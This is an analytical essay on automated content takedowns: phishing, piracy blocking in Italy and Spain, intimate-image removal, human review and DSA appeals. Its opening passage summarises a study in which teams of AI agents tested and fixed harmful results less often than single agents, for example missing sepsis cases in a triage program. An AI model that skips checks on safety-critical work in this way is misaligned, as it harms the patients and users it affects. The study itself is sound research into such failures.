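More recently, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a group of agents checks its work less than one agent does. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. They repeated the comparison with five of Anthropic's models, with about 30 runs for a typical combination of model and arrangement.

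In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the program on another 100. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between catching sepsis cases and limiting the cost.

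| Model | How far the team's detection rate fell below the single agent's |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About 59 percentage points |
| Opus 4.7 | About 36 |
| Opus 4.6 | About 35 |
| Opus 4.1 | About 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 |

In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to choose between more views and less misinformation. Teams did worse here too, by 3 to 17 percentage points. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a more capable model doesn't reliably make the problem better or worse.

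To find out why, the researchers had another AI model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, seen harmful results and tried to fix them. With Mythos Preview on the sepsis task, teams did all of these less often than single agents. Across the five models, these behaviours accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap, but only 16% of the gap in the news task, which was not statistically significant. The researchers assigned agents to work alone or in teams, so the team structure caused the gap. But they didn't control how much the agents tested, so the 84% could partly reflect something else.

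Adding reviewers didn't reliably help. The researchers tried separate reviewers, coders reviewing each other's work, and review by the manager. In some runs they also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole program, but the gap remained. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this combination raised the detection rate by an average of about 32 percentage points across the models, compared with an ordinary team.

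Takedowns resemble the experiment in that a vendor may check only whether a page matches and a registrar only whether a deadline has passed. But the experiment gives little evidence of how often that happens. The agents shared a goal, a workspace and a manager, whereas a vendor and a registrar are different businesses and may never speak to each other. Many takedown systems follow fixed rules and don't use language models. The researchers also tested only Claude models, on tasks with no right answer, and treated the single agent's choice as the standard. A single agent handling false phishing reports might do no better than a team.

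### Bad tools and weak incentives

Interactions between automated systems may not be needed to explain takedown failures. Registrars have blunt tools, and companies lose little when they wrongly remove something. These two facts explain a lot, and would do so even if one company ran the whole process.

Many of the known mistakes also have a single, ordinary cause, such as a crude keyword filter or a click on the wrong line. In the itch.io case, only the registrar's handling of the complaint took the site offline, which suggests a problem with one company's procedures more than with chains in general. The figures from Namecheap and Spaceship also suggest this, since registrars that check reports can stop many of them.

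People had a similar argument about the flash crash. Daly wrote in *The Telltale Trade* that the cause was a badly timed trade and "wasn't a systemic issue", and questioned using a "fire-and-forget algorithm" for such a large order. This view has some support, because the same fund manager had made a trade at least as large within the previous year, partly by hand and over about five hours, apparently without a crash. However, the market was already in trouble on 6 May, so the two trades aren't directly comparable.

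In the statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a member of the US futures regulator, concluded instead that "there was no one culprit". CME Group (2010), which ran the E-Mini market, also played down the single order, saying it made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was selling. The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the program aimed for 9% of volume however large the volume was. CME also had an interest in showing that its market had worked properly. Hammond and colleagues report that later studies concluded high-frequency trading contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

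Both sides can be right about the flash crash. The program would probably have caused much less trouble if it had considered the price, but it became so dangerous because of how other programs reacted to it. Similarly, a price limit would have fixed the problem with the book, but neither seller's rule was absurd.

The ordinary explanation is enough for most documented takedowns, however. Checking the reported link would have prevented the itch.io takedown, for example. The interaction between systems explains more about the Radix deadlock. A stronger incentive to avoid mistakes might have made both companies more careful about the original decision, but it wouldn't have shown either company that the other was waiting. Such a deadlock can also happen without software if two government offices each refuse to stamp a form until the other has stamped it, though a clerk might find it easier to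 resolve by calling the other office.

The two explanations also overlap, because weak incentives may be why a company accepts another company's answer without checking it. The chain model then shows how much damage this does.

### How to tell the explanations apart

An intermediary could test whether it copies the sender's decisions by using complaints it already knows to be valid or false. Suppose 1,000 of them are false, and the sender's check and the intermediary's each catch 80% when working alone. About 40 false complaints will get past both checks if the checks are independent, and 200 will if the intermediary always accepts the sender's answer. If 120 get through, that would be consistent with the intermediary copying the sender half the time.

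It would also fit a company that never copies but finds the same pages difficult. To tell these explanations apart, the intermediary could hide the sender's name and label in a random half of cases, while still showing the page and the original work. If its reviewers or software refused more false complaints when the sender was hidden, they must have been deferring to the sender. If hiding the name made no difference, better reviewers or tools would be the more promising remedy. The test should include valid complaints too, because reviewers might refuse more complaints of every kind when they have less information.

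A second experiment could change the information companies pass to each other while keeping their tools and incentives the same. For example, a registrar could get the vendor's screenshot and the host's decision with half of its complaints. If that half led to fewer wrongful suspensions, lost information was part of the problem. If it didn't, the registrar probably wasn't using the information it already had.

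Replacing the software at one step with people who follow the same instructions and deadlines would show whether automation itself makes a difference. If the people caused just as many deadlocks and unnecessary suspensions, the procedure would be at fault.

Past takedowns could also provide evidence, but only if someone could combine the companies' records. Financial regulators were able to reconstruct the flash crash almost second by second, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page lists preliminary findings from 12 days after it. By contrast, the public still can't tell whether a person or a program disabled itch.io. For blocklists, the most useful records would show when each list added a domain. If one list nearly always adds domains a few minutes after another, and almost never adds one first, it is probably copying the other.

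## When should a person check before the system acts?

The best argument for letting software act first is that some harms happen faster than people can check complaints. Somebody may be typing a password into a fake bank page while a reviewer reads the report about it. The victims of a slow decision may also lose far more than the owner of a page that is offline for an afternoon.

### How quickly phishing finds its victims

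Adam Oest and colleagues measured how quickly phishing attacks unfold in *Sunrise to Sunset* (2020). Fake pages often load images and other files from the real company's website, so the company's logs can show when people visit the fakes. On average, 21 hours passed between the first victim's visit and the last. Security companies detected the attack about nine hours after the first visit, and browser warnings took another seven hours to reach their full effect. By then the average attack was three-quarters over.

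Vendors' figures suggest that individual victims react even faster. *Why Johnny can't rely on anti-phishing educational interventions to protect himself* (2020) cites a Verizon report in which the first victim fell for a phishing email within 82 seconds, and most of those who clicked did so in just over an hour. These figures are second-hand, and they measure how quickly people respond to an email, not how long a page stays dangerous, since attackers can keep sending new emails that lead to the same page.

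Some studies report much longer times because they measure from an earlier point. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found a median of 16.3 days between registration and detection for domains that attackers registered, and 86 days for compromised domains. Much of that time may have passed before the attack began, so these figures don't show that reviewers can wait weeks to act.

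Even the 21-hour figure leaves time for a quick check. If an attack is discovered after nine hours and the remaining victims arrive evenly over the next twelve, about 1.4% of them will arrive during a ten-minute check. If the report sits in a queue overnight, nearly all of them could arrive before anyone reads it. The need for speed is therefore a much stronger reason to avoid queues than to skip the check.

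Reviewers' working hours also matter. *The Anatomy of Deception* (2023) examined a large campaign in which victims were most likely to respond during working hours and early in the week. A company with few reviewers could at least have them on duty then.

People can supply evidence quickly too. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) timed employees' reports of simulated phishing emails. It estimated that if 100 people at a company received the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 would report it, and at least one would probably do so within five minutes.

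Software can be faster still by looking for pages nobody has reported. *PhishLumos* (2025) presents a system that starts from one phishing URL and writes rules to find the rest of the campaign. It found 77,391 URLs that were missing from the researchers' original data, and at least one of 90 security scanners later flagged 80.5% of them. The researchers take the remaining 15,070 as a sign of how well phishing pages avoid detection. Some probably were phishing pages, but others could have been legitimate, and a flag from only one of the 90 scanners would be weak evidence against the rest. A registrar that suspended every domain on the list might have prevented a lot of fraud, but it wouldn't have known how many legitimate websites it had taken down.

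### Forty-eight hours for intimate images

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act became law in May 2025. Since May 2026, it has given platforms that host users' content 48 hours from a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent. Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), a reprinted notice from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), explains that the duty also covers deepfakes and copies of the image.

The FTC enforces the deadline. It sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, and in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) it asks victims to report platforms that miss the deadline.

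Speed matters because deleting the first copy of an image doesn't undo the harm once other people have saved and reposted it. A mistaken removal usually does much less harm, since the duty to remove images applies to companies that can delete one image without affecting anything else.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act protects uploaders less than the DMCA does. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* calls for a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief good-faith statement and contact details, which closely follows the Act's own list. The sender doesn't have to swear to anything under penalty of perjury. The Act has no counter-notice procedure, so an uploader whose lawful picture is removed has no statutory way to get it restored. Platforms risk a penalty if they leave an image up, but the Act protects them from liability for removing it in good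 faith, even if it turns out to be lawful.

A reviewer can prevent only some mistaken takedowns. If someone reports a newspaper's photograph of a politician giving a speech, anyone can see that it isn't an intimate image. Consent is harder to judge, because a picture that an adult performer chose to publish may look the same as one that a former partner leaked. The uploader may have a contract or message that shows consent, but the Act doesn't require the platform to ask for it.

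The two-day statutory deadline leaves enough time to ask the uploader about a reported image. A platform could hide the image immediately, write to the uploader, and have a person decide whether to restore it. This would protect the victim at least as well as the deadline does, though a platform that restores an image by mistake still takes a legal risk.

### Thirty minutes for a football match

Live sport has the shortest deadlines because a pirated stream does most of its damage before the event ends. Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, has run a system called Piracy Shield since February 2024. Rights holders submit IP addresses and hostnames (full names such as drive.usercontent.google.com), and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes.

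Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues explain in *90th Minute* that rights holders must attach evidence of the piracy. The platform stores this evidence, but neither AGCOM nor the internet providers assess it before the block takes effect. The law makes the rights holder responsible for the accuracy of the request.

In its first month, the system blocked a Cloudflare address and made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. At 18:56 on 19 October 2024, a rights holder asked it to block drive.usercontent.google.com, which supports Google Drive and YouTube. Both services went down in Italy for several hours, and some users still had trouble the next day because resolvers had cached the old answer.

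The 30-minute deadline left enough time to prevent that mistake. Anyone who read the hostname would have recognised Google's name in a few seconds, but the procedure didn't assign anyone to read it.

AGCOM doesn't publish its list of blocks, so Sommese and colleagues used a leaked copy and checked it against two websites that look up individual addresses. The list had 10,918 IP addresses and more than 42,000 hostnames, which rights holders submitted in 3,782 requests over 16 months. The researchers then looked for other websites that depended on the blocked addresses.

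The researchers found 7,114 hostnames that the blocks still affected, of which 1,931 answered when contacted. They opened the pages and judged that 617 were related to streaming and 510 were not. They could not classify the other 804. Blocks on IP addresses, rather than hostnames, caused 508 of the 510 confirmed mistakes. The wrongly blocked sites included those of a car mechanic, an accountant and a nunnery. The researchers also found 665 unrelated sites among those that earlier blocks had affected.

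These numbers are minimums, because the researchers couldn't see every website and counted only pages that still worked. Domains blocked by mistake stayed blocked for about 320 days on average, although a football match lasts about two hours. At the time of the study, 98.6% of the blocked IP addresses were still on the list. One address had passed to a legitimate Portuguese hosting company, which noticed that it had lost email contact with Italian customers. It asked its supplier for a new address without learning why the old one didn't work.

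Since October 2024, owners have been able to ask AGCOM to lift a block, which can take up to five days, but this only helps owners who know about the block. Meanwhile, some pirates moved to other addresses. Of 6,630 blocked hostnames with suitable records, 4,039 later pointed to at least one address that wasn't on the list, which suggests that many of their operators had evaded the block.

In March 2025, AGCOM extended the system to films and television series. A 30-minute deadline makes sense for a two-hour match, but less so for a film, which will still be worth watching the next day.

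### LaLiga and the shared addresses

In Spain, the football league LaLiga and a broadcaster obtained a court order in December 2024 that makes internet providers block addresses linked to pirate streams during matches. LaLiga says the blocks are needed to prevent losses of up to €700 million a year (Camiña, 2026, *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?*).

Many of the blocked addresses belong to Cloudflare, which puts large numbers of customers behind the same few addresses. OONI, a non-profit that measures internet censorship, studied the effect of these blocks in *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*. Between January and June 2026, volunteers in Spain ran an app that tried to connect to websites. OONI counted an address as blocked if more than 90% of attempts from a Spanish network failed within an hour while almost all attempts from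 Germany succeeded. It then worked out which of 9.2 million domains used those addresses.

The blocks affected 554,507 of the domains, or about 6%, at some point during matches. In a typical match hour, blocking between 4 and 20 addresses affected more than 400,000 domains. About nine in ten of the affected domains were on Cloudflare's main network, and a single Squarespace address accounted for another 18,592. The affected sites include the pirate sites that LaLiga was after, but also Amnesty International's Irish site, the Australian Senate's site and Australia's register for people who want to stop themselves from gambling.

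Cloudflare partly sponsored the research, and LaLiga has questioned its methods. OONI began recording which domains used which addresses only in May, so the earlier figures are estimates, and it couldn't confirm that every affected domain was completely unreachable. But it also missed any blocked address that its volunteers didn't test. Even if the true number of affected domains were half the estimate, blocking a few addresses would still have cut off more than a quarter of a million.

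The Spanish blocks mostly ended soon after the matches did, so they were much shorter than the Italian ones, but they can still add up. *LaLiga bloquea durante 115 horas un negocio en Alicante* (Bustos, 2026) describes a consultant who had gone 115 hours without access to their own business.

A human check before each block might not have changed much in Spain. The blocked addresses are known to be shared, and in March 2025 the court that had issued the blocking order refused requests from Cloudflare and the security association RootedCON to annul it. Reviewers can stop an accidental block on Google Drive, but they can't do much about collateral damage that a court has let stand.

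LaLiga's IP blocks remain in force. Spain's Constitutional Court declined to hear RootedCON's appeal on 27 November 2026, Van der Sar reports in *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks*. The court found that the appeal lacked the special constitutional significance that Spanish law requires, and did not rule on whether the blocks are lawful or proportionate. It also turned away Cloudflare's appeal, according to ADSLZone's *El Constitucional se pronuncia sobre los bloqueos de LaLiga* (2026). The European Court of Human Rights may still be an option.

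Politicians have not settled the matter either. A committee of Spain's Congress rejected a non-binding proposal against IP blocking in October 2025. By the following June, Congress wanted to ban the practice, according to *Tebas tiene coartada para seguir bloqueando internet durante el Mundial* (Bustos, 2026), but the blocks resumed with the new season. In November they made internet provider Movistar's support forum unreachable.

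In Italy, AGCOM fined Cloudflare €14.25 million in December 2025 for not complying with a blocking order. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield* reports that an administrative court upheld the fine in July 2026 and that Cloudflare will appeal, though Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative court dismissed Cloudflare's appeal and confirmed EUR 14.25 million fine* dates the ruling to 24 June. Cloudflare argues that the Piracy Shield system violates EU law. Its *Standing up for the open Internet* says that the European Commission criticised the system's lack of oversight in a June 2025 letter, and that the same court ordered AGCOM in December to hand over the records behind its blocks.

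### How many reviewers would it take?

People could check every Piracy Shield request. Rights holders submitted an average of about 110 addresses and hostnames a day. Sunday accounted for 38% of requests, and if it also accounted for 38% of the addresses and hostnames, about 290 arrived on a typical Sunday. One person spending a minute on each could check them all in just under five hours. Even if all 290 arrived in the same half-hour, ten people could finish before the deadline.

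Google's search engine is a much harder case. The number of reviewers on duty each day is

*reviewers = URLs per day × share that a person sees × minutes per URL ÷ 480,*

since an eight-hour shift has 480 minutes. At 14 million URLs a day and one minute per URL, Google would need about 29,200 people every day of the year. Allowing for weekends and holidays, it would have to employ about 48,000. At the $40 an hour used earlier, their time would cost $3.4 billion a year.

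| What a person sees | URLs a day | Minutes each | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 14,000,000 | 1 | 29,200 |
| Everything except duplicates and links that aren't in Google's index | 7,980,000 | 1 | 16,600 |
| One URL in 100 | 140,000 | 5 | 1,460 |
| One URL in 1,000 | 14,000 | 5 | 146 |

The last two rows assume that software sends people only the cases that most need human review, which also gives reviewers more time for each. These would be severe cases, where the action could close an account or take down a whole site; contested cases, where the target has objected; and unusual cases, such as a complaint about a government page or a news article. If people reviewed one URL in 1,000, their time would cost about $17 million a year.

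How much this helps depends on how well the software chooses. Suppose 0.1% of the URLs are mistakes, or 14,000 a day. If the software picked one URL in 100 at random, reviewers would see only 140 of the mistakes and could spend all day on accurate complaints about pirate sites. If it picked well enough to include half of the mistakes, they would see 7,000, about one in every 20 cases.

Mistaken complaints about little-known sites can look ordinary, and any filter can miss them, so a company also needs to check some complaints at random to learn what its filter misses.

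Human review is much more manageable for registrars. At six minutes per report, reading every phishing report that the registrars Namecheap and Spaceship received in 2025 would take about 25 full-time employees. Checking only the 27% in which they confirmed phishing would take about seven. This review would be among the most valuable in the system because registrars can only act on whole domains.

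### Do reviewers correct the machine?

All this assumes that reviewers recognise the mistakes they see. People often follow automated advice even when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans. They showed the radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong.

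| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the best group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. If takedown reviewers did as badly, they would catch between about 1,400 and 3,200 of the 7,000 mistakes in the example above. The comparison is probably too harsh for obvious errors, since it's much easier to tell an article about the ocean from pornography than to rate a scan. But it may be reasonable for questions such as fair use, or whether a fan page is impersonating a brand.

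Evidence from real decisions is more encouraging. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline where staff used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

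One plausible explanation is that the hotline staff had their own information. They had spoken to callers and could look at a family's records, while the radiologists had only the scan and the suggestion. A takedown reviewer who sees just a link, a label and a confidence score has less information than either group. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation, but it is a good reason to show reviewers the page itself before they see the software's assessment.

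Accurate software can also make the reviewer's job harder. If 999 out of 1,000 complaints are right, a reviewer may approve hundreds in a row and stop looking closely. Automattic's staff reject most of the copyright notices they read, so they have a reason to stay alert.

### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The main requirement for human involvement in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies at the appeal stage. Under Article 20, online platforms must give users at least six months to complain, free of charge, about decisions to remove content, restrict an account or refuse a report. Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means".

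This requirement doesn't apply to the first decision. A platform may use software to remove a video and close the account, as long as people are involved once the user complains. It's unclear how involved they must be. An employee who reads every complaint would meet the requirement, but a platform might argue that one who approves the software's recommendations in batches does too. Given the mammography study, batch approval seems to have little value.

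The article also doesn't apply to most small companies. It covers online platforms but not every intermediary, so someone whose registrar takes away their domain can't normally rely on it.

According to the European Commission, users challenged about 165 million platform decisions in roughly two years, and platforms reversed nearly 30% of them, or almost 50 million. As with YouTube's disputes, this rate covers only challenged decisions, so it is not the error rate of all removals. It also doesn't measure how well human review works, because some reversals may have followed new information from the user.

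Users can also take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The Commission says these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, reported overturning the platform's decision in more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so rulings. Many of those were default rulings, which users won because the platform hadn't supplied the content.

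A win by default doesn't prove the platform was wrong, but the outside bodies' results suggest that platforms' own reviews leave many mistakes uncorrected, at least among the few cases that reach those bodies. If the 165 million complaints were spread evenly over two years, there were more than 20,000 internal complaints for every outside dispute.

The bodies' decisions aren't binding and can normally take up to 90 days. That wait may be acceptable for an old holiday video, but not for election coverage or a shop that loses sales every day. Someone like Samantha Shokin, whose counter-notices failed until a reporter intervened, might still prefer a reasoned answer within 90 days to no answer.

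### Before, soon after or on appeal

Deciding when to check means comparing the harm a real violation does before a reviewer reaches it with the harm a mistaken takedown does to an innocent owner before someone corrects it.

Suppose that 90% of complaints are right, that a mistaken removal costs its victim $5 an hour, and that a reviewer takes two hours to reach each complaint. An appeal takes two weeks, about the minimum under the DMCA, and every innocent owner appeals. A fake bank page costs its victims $200 an hour, while a copied product photograph costs the photographer 10 cents an hour. The average harm per complaint is then:

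| When a person checks | Fake bank page | Copied photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | $360 | $0.18 |
| Two hours after the action | $1 | $1 |
| Only on appeal | $168 | $168 |

The best choice for the bank page is to act at once and have a person check two hours later, but for the photograph it is better to have a person check first. Relying on appeals is never the best choice in these examples, and it would look worse if some innocent owners never appealed.

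Appeals are attractive because they need fewer reviewers than checking every case. Checking every case takes the same staff time whether it happens before the action or soon after, so a company that has the staff for either should choose between them based on the harm.

The example assumes that the company can undo its action quickly and completely. It can do this with a warning page or a hidden image, but less easily with a suspended domain or a news channel closed just before an election. The harder an action is to undo, the stronger the case for having a person check first, even when the complaint is urgent.

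| Harm | When a person should check | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing on a new domain with no other content | Soon after the action, ideally within an hour or two | Victims arrive quickly, and an innocent owner probably has little to lose yet |
| Phishing on an older or shared domain | Before suspension; a warning on the page can come first | Suspension would cut off other people's sites and email |
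| Intimate images | Soon after hiding the image | Copies spread, but a company can restore one hidden image easily |
| Live sport | Before the block, within minutes | The stream is urgent, but there are few enough requests to check |
| Copyright or trademark complaint to a host | Before removal, where the volume allows | Waiting a day usually does little harm |
| Bulk complaints to a search engine | Before removal for selected cases; on appeal for the rest | Nobody can read 14 million links a day |
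| Closing an account or suspending a portfolio | Before the action | The loss is large and one mistake affects everything |

The last row needs an exception for an account that is actively attacking people, such as one sending thousands of phishing messages. Even then, the company can stop the messages first and have a person decide about the account.

### What a reviewer needs

A human checkpoint, where a person can stop an action before it takes effect or continues, works only as well as that person's working conditions allow. A company could truthfully say that people review its takedowns even if it shows an employee 500 cases a day, which leaves little time for each.

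Reviewers first need enough time. In a minute, a reviewer can see that a reported page no longer exists, that two articles are different or that a hostname belongs to Google, and such a check would have caught many of the mistakes in earlier sections. Judging fair use or working out which of two recordings came first takes longer, and a reviewer with a quota will be tempted to accept the software's suggestion. The company therefore has to let reviewers set hard cases aside without penalizing them for it.

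The reviewer also needs to see the live page, the work or brand that the complainant says it copies, and what else the action would switch off. For a domain, the reviewer also needs to know how old it is and whether other people use it. The two hours a registrar might spend on a suspicious domain are wasted if the reviewer sees only the word "phishing".

Reviewers need the authority to act on the evidence they see, including the power to refuse a request, choose a narrower action and undo a colleague's decision. They shouldn't have to justify a refusal more thoroughly than an approval. Internet providers in Italy have no formal way to challenge a Piracy Shield request, so an engineer who noticed Google's name on 19 October 2024 would still have had a legal duty to block it.

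The target's reply is often the most important evidence, because the complainant has no reason to mention a licence, an earlier agreement or that the page is already gone. When a check comes before the action, the company should normally contact the target first and give them a realistic amount of time to answer. When the action can't wait, the company should ask for a reply when it acts. The reply should then reach the person reviewing the case, which apparently didn't happen with itch.io.

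## Which rules and designs keep the response in proportion?

A reviewer who doubts a complaint needs options besides approving or rejecting it. Rules can provide them, and software can apply some of these rules without a reviewer. There is little evidence for most of the rules, so the case for each rests largely on reasoning about how it would work.

### Write first to whoever can delete the page

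Before considering a domain suspension, a registrar could require the complainant to show that it has contacted the site's operator and host and given them a set time to respond. The EU's Digital Services Act supports this approach. Its preamble says requests should generally go to the provider that can act against the specific item, so that lawful content stays available. The preamble isn't binding, but Article 14 requires every intermediary, including registrars, to enforce its own terms in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner".

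No one knows how many suspensions such a rule would prevent, but it would apply often, since almost a third of the phishing indicators in Mohamed Hamed's sample were on hosting platforms.

Phishers will ignore complaints, and so will some hosts, so the rule needs a short deadline, perhaps three hours for phishing and several days for copyright, after which the registrar may act. It also needs an exception for new domains that contain only a fake bank page.

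### Smaller steps and expiry dates

Graduated action means starting with the mildest step likely to stop the harm and going further only if that fails, as Cloudflare does with its warnings on phishing pages.

The same idea can limit when an investigation of one domain extends to a customer's whole portfolio. NCSG's *DNS Abuse Mitigation PDP* (2026), a June presentation by ICANN's non-commercial users, proposed a stricter trigger for associated domain checks. A registrar would have to search for other domains only if it had a confirmed abusive domain and at least one credible sign of coordinated activity. Draft wording from that time also said that an investigation "IS NOT a general audit" of the customer's portfolio. GNSO included neither limit in its August report.

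The stricter trigger would have let some campaigns continue, because a careful attacker leaves few signs of coordination. But it only determined when a registrar had to search, so a suspicious registrar could still have searched voluntarily.

An expiry date limits a suspension or block by ending it automatically unless someone reviews the evidence again and renews it. If Italy's mistaken Piracy Shield blocks had expired after four hours, instead of lasting about 320 days on average, they would have cut off innocent sites for less than a thousandth of the time.

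An attacker could wait for a suspension to expire and then start again. This risk is fairly small for phishing, because the average attack in Oest's study ended about 21 hours after the first victim arrived, and a suspension could last a week. A program could check the page just before the suspension expires and prompt a person to renew it if the fake login form is still there.

### Stop the clock when the owner replies

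Registrars often give a customer a deadline to deal with a complaint. Under a pause rule, any response from the customer would pause the deadline until a person had read the response. YouTube similarly puts a channel's closure on hold when the owner has sent enough counter-notices.

Contacting customers before acting can go wrong, as it did when the registrar Trustname took this approach and left fake bank sites online for weeks. A phisher can reply to an email as easily as anyone else, and could keep replying.

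A pause therefore shouldn't protect a page that is still doing harm. It could apply only if the reported page is gone or behind a warning, and only once per complaint. At the earlier example's loss rate of $200 an hour, a 24-hour pause would cost victims $4,800 if a fake bank page stayed up, but nothing if the owner had already deleted it.

The rule also fails if the reply never arrives, as may have happened with itch.io. An automatic receipt would help, because an owner who didn't get one would know to try again.

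### A halt when the action outgrows the complaint

With an automatic halt, the software compares what someone reported with what the action would affect, and waits for a person's approval if the action would affect far more. In the itch.io case, BrandShield reported one page and the registrar took at least 200,000 listings offline, so even a limit of 1,000 listings per reported page would have triggered a halt.

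A platform can count the affected items exactly. Registrars can't see a site's pages, but they can check how old the domain is, how much traffic it gets and whether it handles email. They can also consult the Public Suffix List, which names domains such as pages.dev where unrelated people run their own sites.

A registrar would need a reviewer on duty because a halted takedown won't resolve itself, whereas share prices recovered after the five-second trading pause in the flash crash. The workload looks manageable. Namecheap and Spaceship confirmed about 320 phishing reports a day in 2025. If 5% of those triggered a halt and each review took ten minutes, one person could finish the day's 16 reviews in under three hours.

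Criminals might try to exploit the limit by filling a phishing site with thousands of junk pages. It would be better to count the other people who depend on the domain instead of pages, because that number is harder to fake. The halt should also block only the broad action, so the company can still show a warning or contact the host at once.

A limit designed for itch.io would give small sites little protection. The coffee website has 300 pages and one owner, so the limit would not stop a registrar from suspending it.

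### Evidence that a program can check

Better complaints would also make a proportionate response easier. NetBeacon Reporter is a free service for reporting phishing, malware and other DNS abuse. It asks for evidence suited to the type of abuse, adds technical information and sends the report to the registrar in a standard format. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, now directs people to it from its online safety hub, according to NetBeacon (2026).

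Structured reports with evidence also help senders. CircleID's *The Reporting Gap* lists poorly documented complaints among the reasons that many phishing sites stay active, and recipients of Anti-RIP's reports on Telegram piracy found the evidence in them helpful. Neither source shows that structured reports reduce wrongful takedowns, although a registrar that can see a screenshot of the page is less likely to mistake a fan page for a fake bank site.

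A longer form burdens someone who has just lost money to a scam, and a language model can fill in every box whether or not the claim is true, so the most useful fields are those a program can test. For phishing, these are the exact address, a recent screenshot, and the location of the form that collects passwords. For copyright, they could include a link to the original and the date it first appeared. The receiving software could reject a report about a page that no longer exists, or send a human reviewer any claim where the "copy" is older than the original.

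### Scores and deposits

An intermediary can also give each sender a score based on how often its past complaints were right. It could then handle complaints from reliable senders quickly and have people check the rest. YouTube uses a simple version of this by limiting Content ID to approved rights holders.

A sender's score has to measure how accurate its complaints are, not how many led to removals. Otherwise, a high score could lead to more removals, which would raise the score further. A company can measure accuracy by having people check a random sample of each sender's complaints, including those that nobody disputed.

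Scores based on a complainant's record disadvantage newcomers most. A photographer making a first complaint has no record, and neither does a scammer who has just invented a company. Treating both as unknown and having a person review their complaints is slower for the photographer, but fairer than treating either as unreliable.

Deposits would make careless complaints cost the sender money. The sender would pay a small sum with each complaint and lose it if the complaint proved false. The closest existing example is the fee that trademark owners pay to start a case under the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute Resolution Policy, which is usually more than $1,000, so nobody files millions of cases.

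Suppose a vendor earns $1 for each successful removal and puts down a $10 deposit. If the intermediary catches every false complaint, it pays the vendor to send a complaint only when

*p × $1 > (1 − p) × $10,*

where *p* is the chance that the complaint is right. The vendor would drop anything less than about 91% likely to be right. If the intermediary catches only one false complaint in ten, the vendor also earns $1 from each of the other nine, and it pays to send anything more than about 9% likely to be right. A deposit therefore does little unless someone checks the complaints.

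Deposits could also tie up a lot of money. At Link-Busters' September rate of 10 million links a day, even a $1 deposit per link, held for two weeks, would come to $140 million. A deposit small enough for bulk senders might not deter anyone, while a large one could keep out individual victims. A compromise could make the first 50 complaints a month free and charge only senders with a poor record, but a dishonest sender could split its complaints among many names.

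### Articles 22 and 23 of the Digital Services Act

Article 23 of the DSA lets platforms act against abusive senders, and in some cases requires it. If someone frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" notices, an online platform must warn them and then stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. The platform must consider the number of unfounded notices, their share of the sender's total, how serious the abuse was and, where possible, the sender's intention. Platforms must also warn, and then suspend, users who frequently post manifestly illegal content.

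This article seems designed for senders like Enforcity, which sent WordPress.com 838 notices, none of which Automattic could act on. But it would do little about a single damaging complaint, or about a fair use dispute where the sender has an arguable case. A sender can also come back under another name. The article generally exempts small companies and does not cover registrars.

This penalty is riskier under American law, because a host that stopped reading a careless vendor's notices could lose its safe harbour over any valid ones it ignored. Congress could protect hosts that temporarily suspend a sender after a warning, though rights holders would reasonably object that their valid complaints would go unanswered. Hosts could address this by letting rights holders complain directly while their vendor is suspended.

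Article 22 lets national regulators give "trusted flagger" status to organisations that have relevant expertise, are independent of platforms, and work accurately and objectively. Platforms must give priority to trusted flaggers' notices but still have to decide whether each one is right. The flaggers publish yearly reports. If a platform tells the regulator that a flagger has sent many inaccurate notices and the regulator opens an investigation, the flagger loses its status while the investigation lasts.

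Priority treatment doesn't stop anyone else from sending bad complaints, and how well it works also depends on who receives the status. *On “Trusted” Flaggers*, by Appelman and Leerssen, examines both police units and arrangements that platforms set up themselves as forms of trusted flagging. A company may find it hard to refuse a request from the police, however weak the evidence. The yearly reports and the power to suspend a flagger offer some protection if somebody reports the errors.

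### The Trusted Notifier Network

The Trusted Notifier Network, a private scheme launched in March 2026, is designed to make careful reporting commercially worthwhile. Alban Kwan, who co-founded and runs it, spent 18 years in domain management and brand protection. Most of the public detail comes from his own articles, which describe what the network is meant to do but include no independent test of whether it works.

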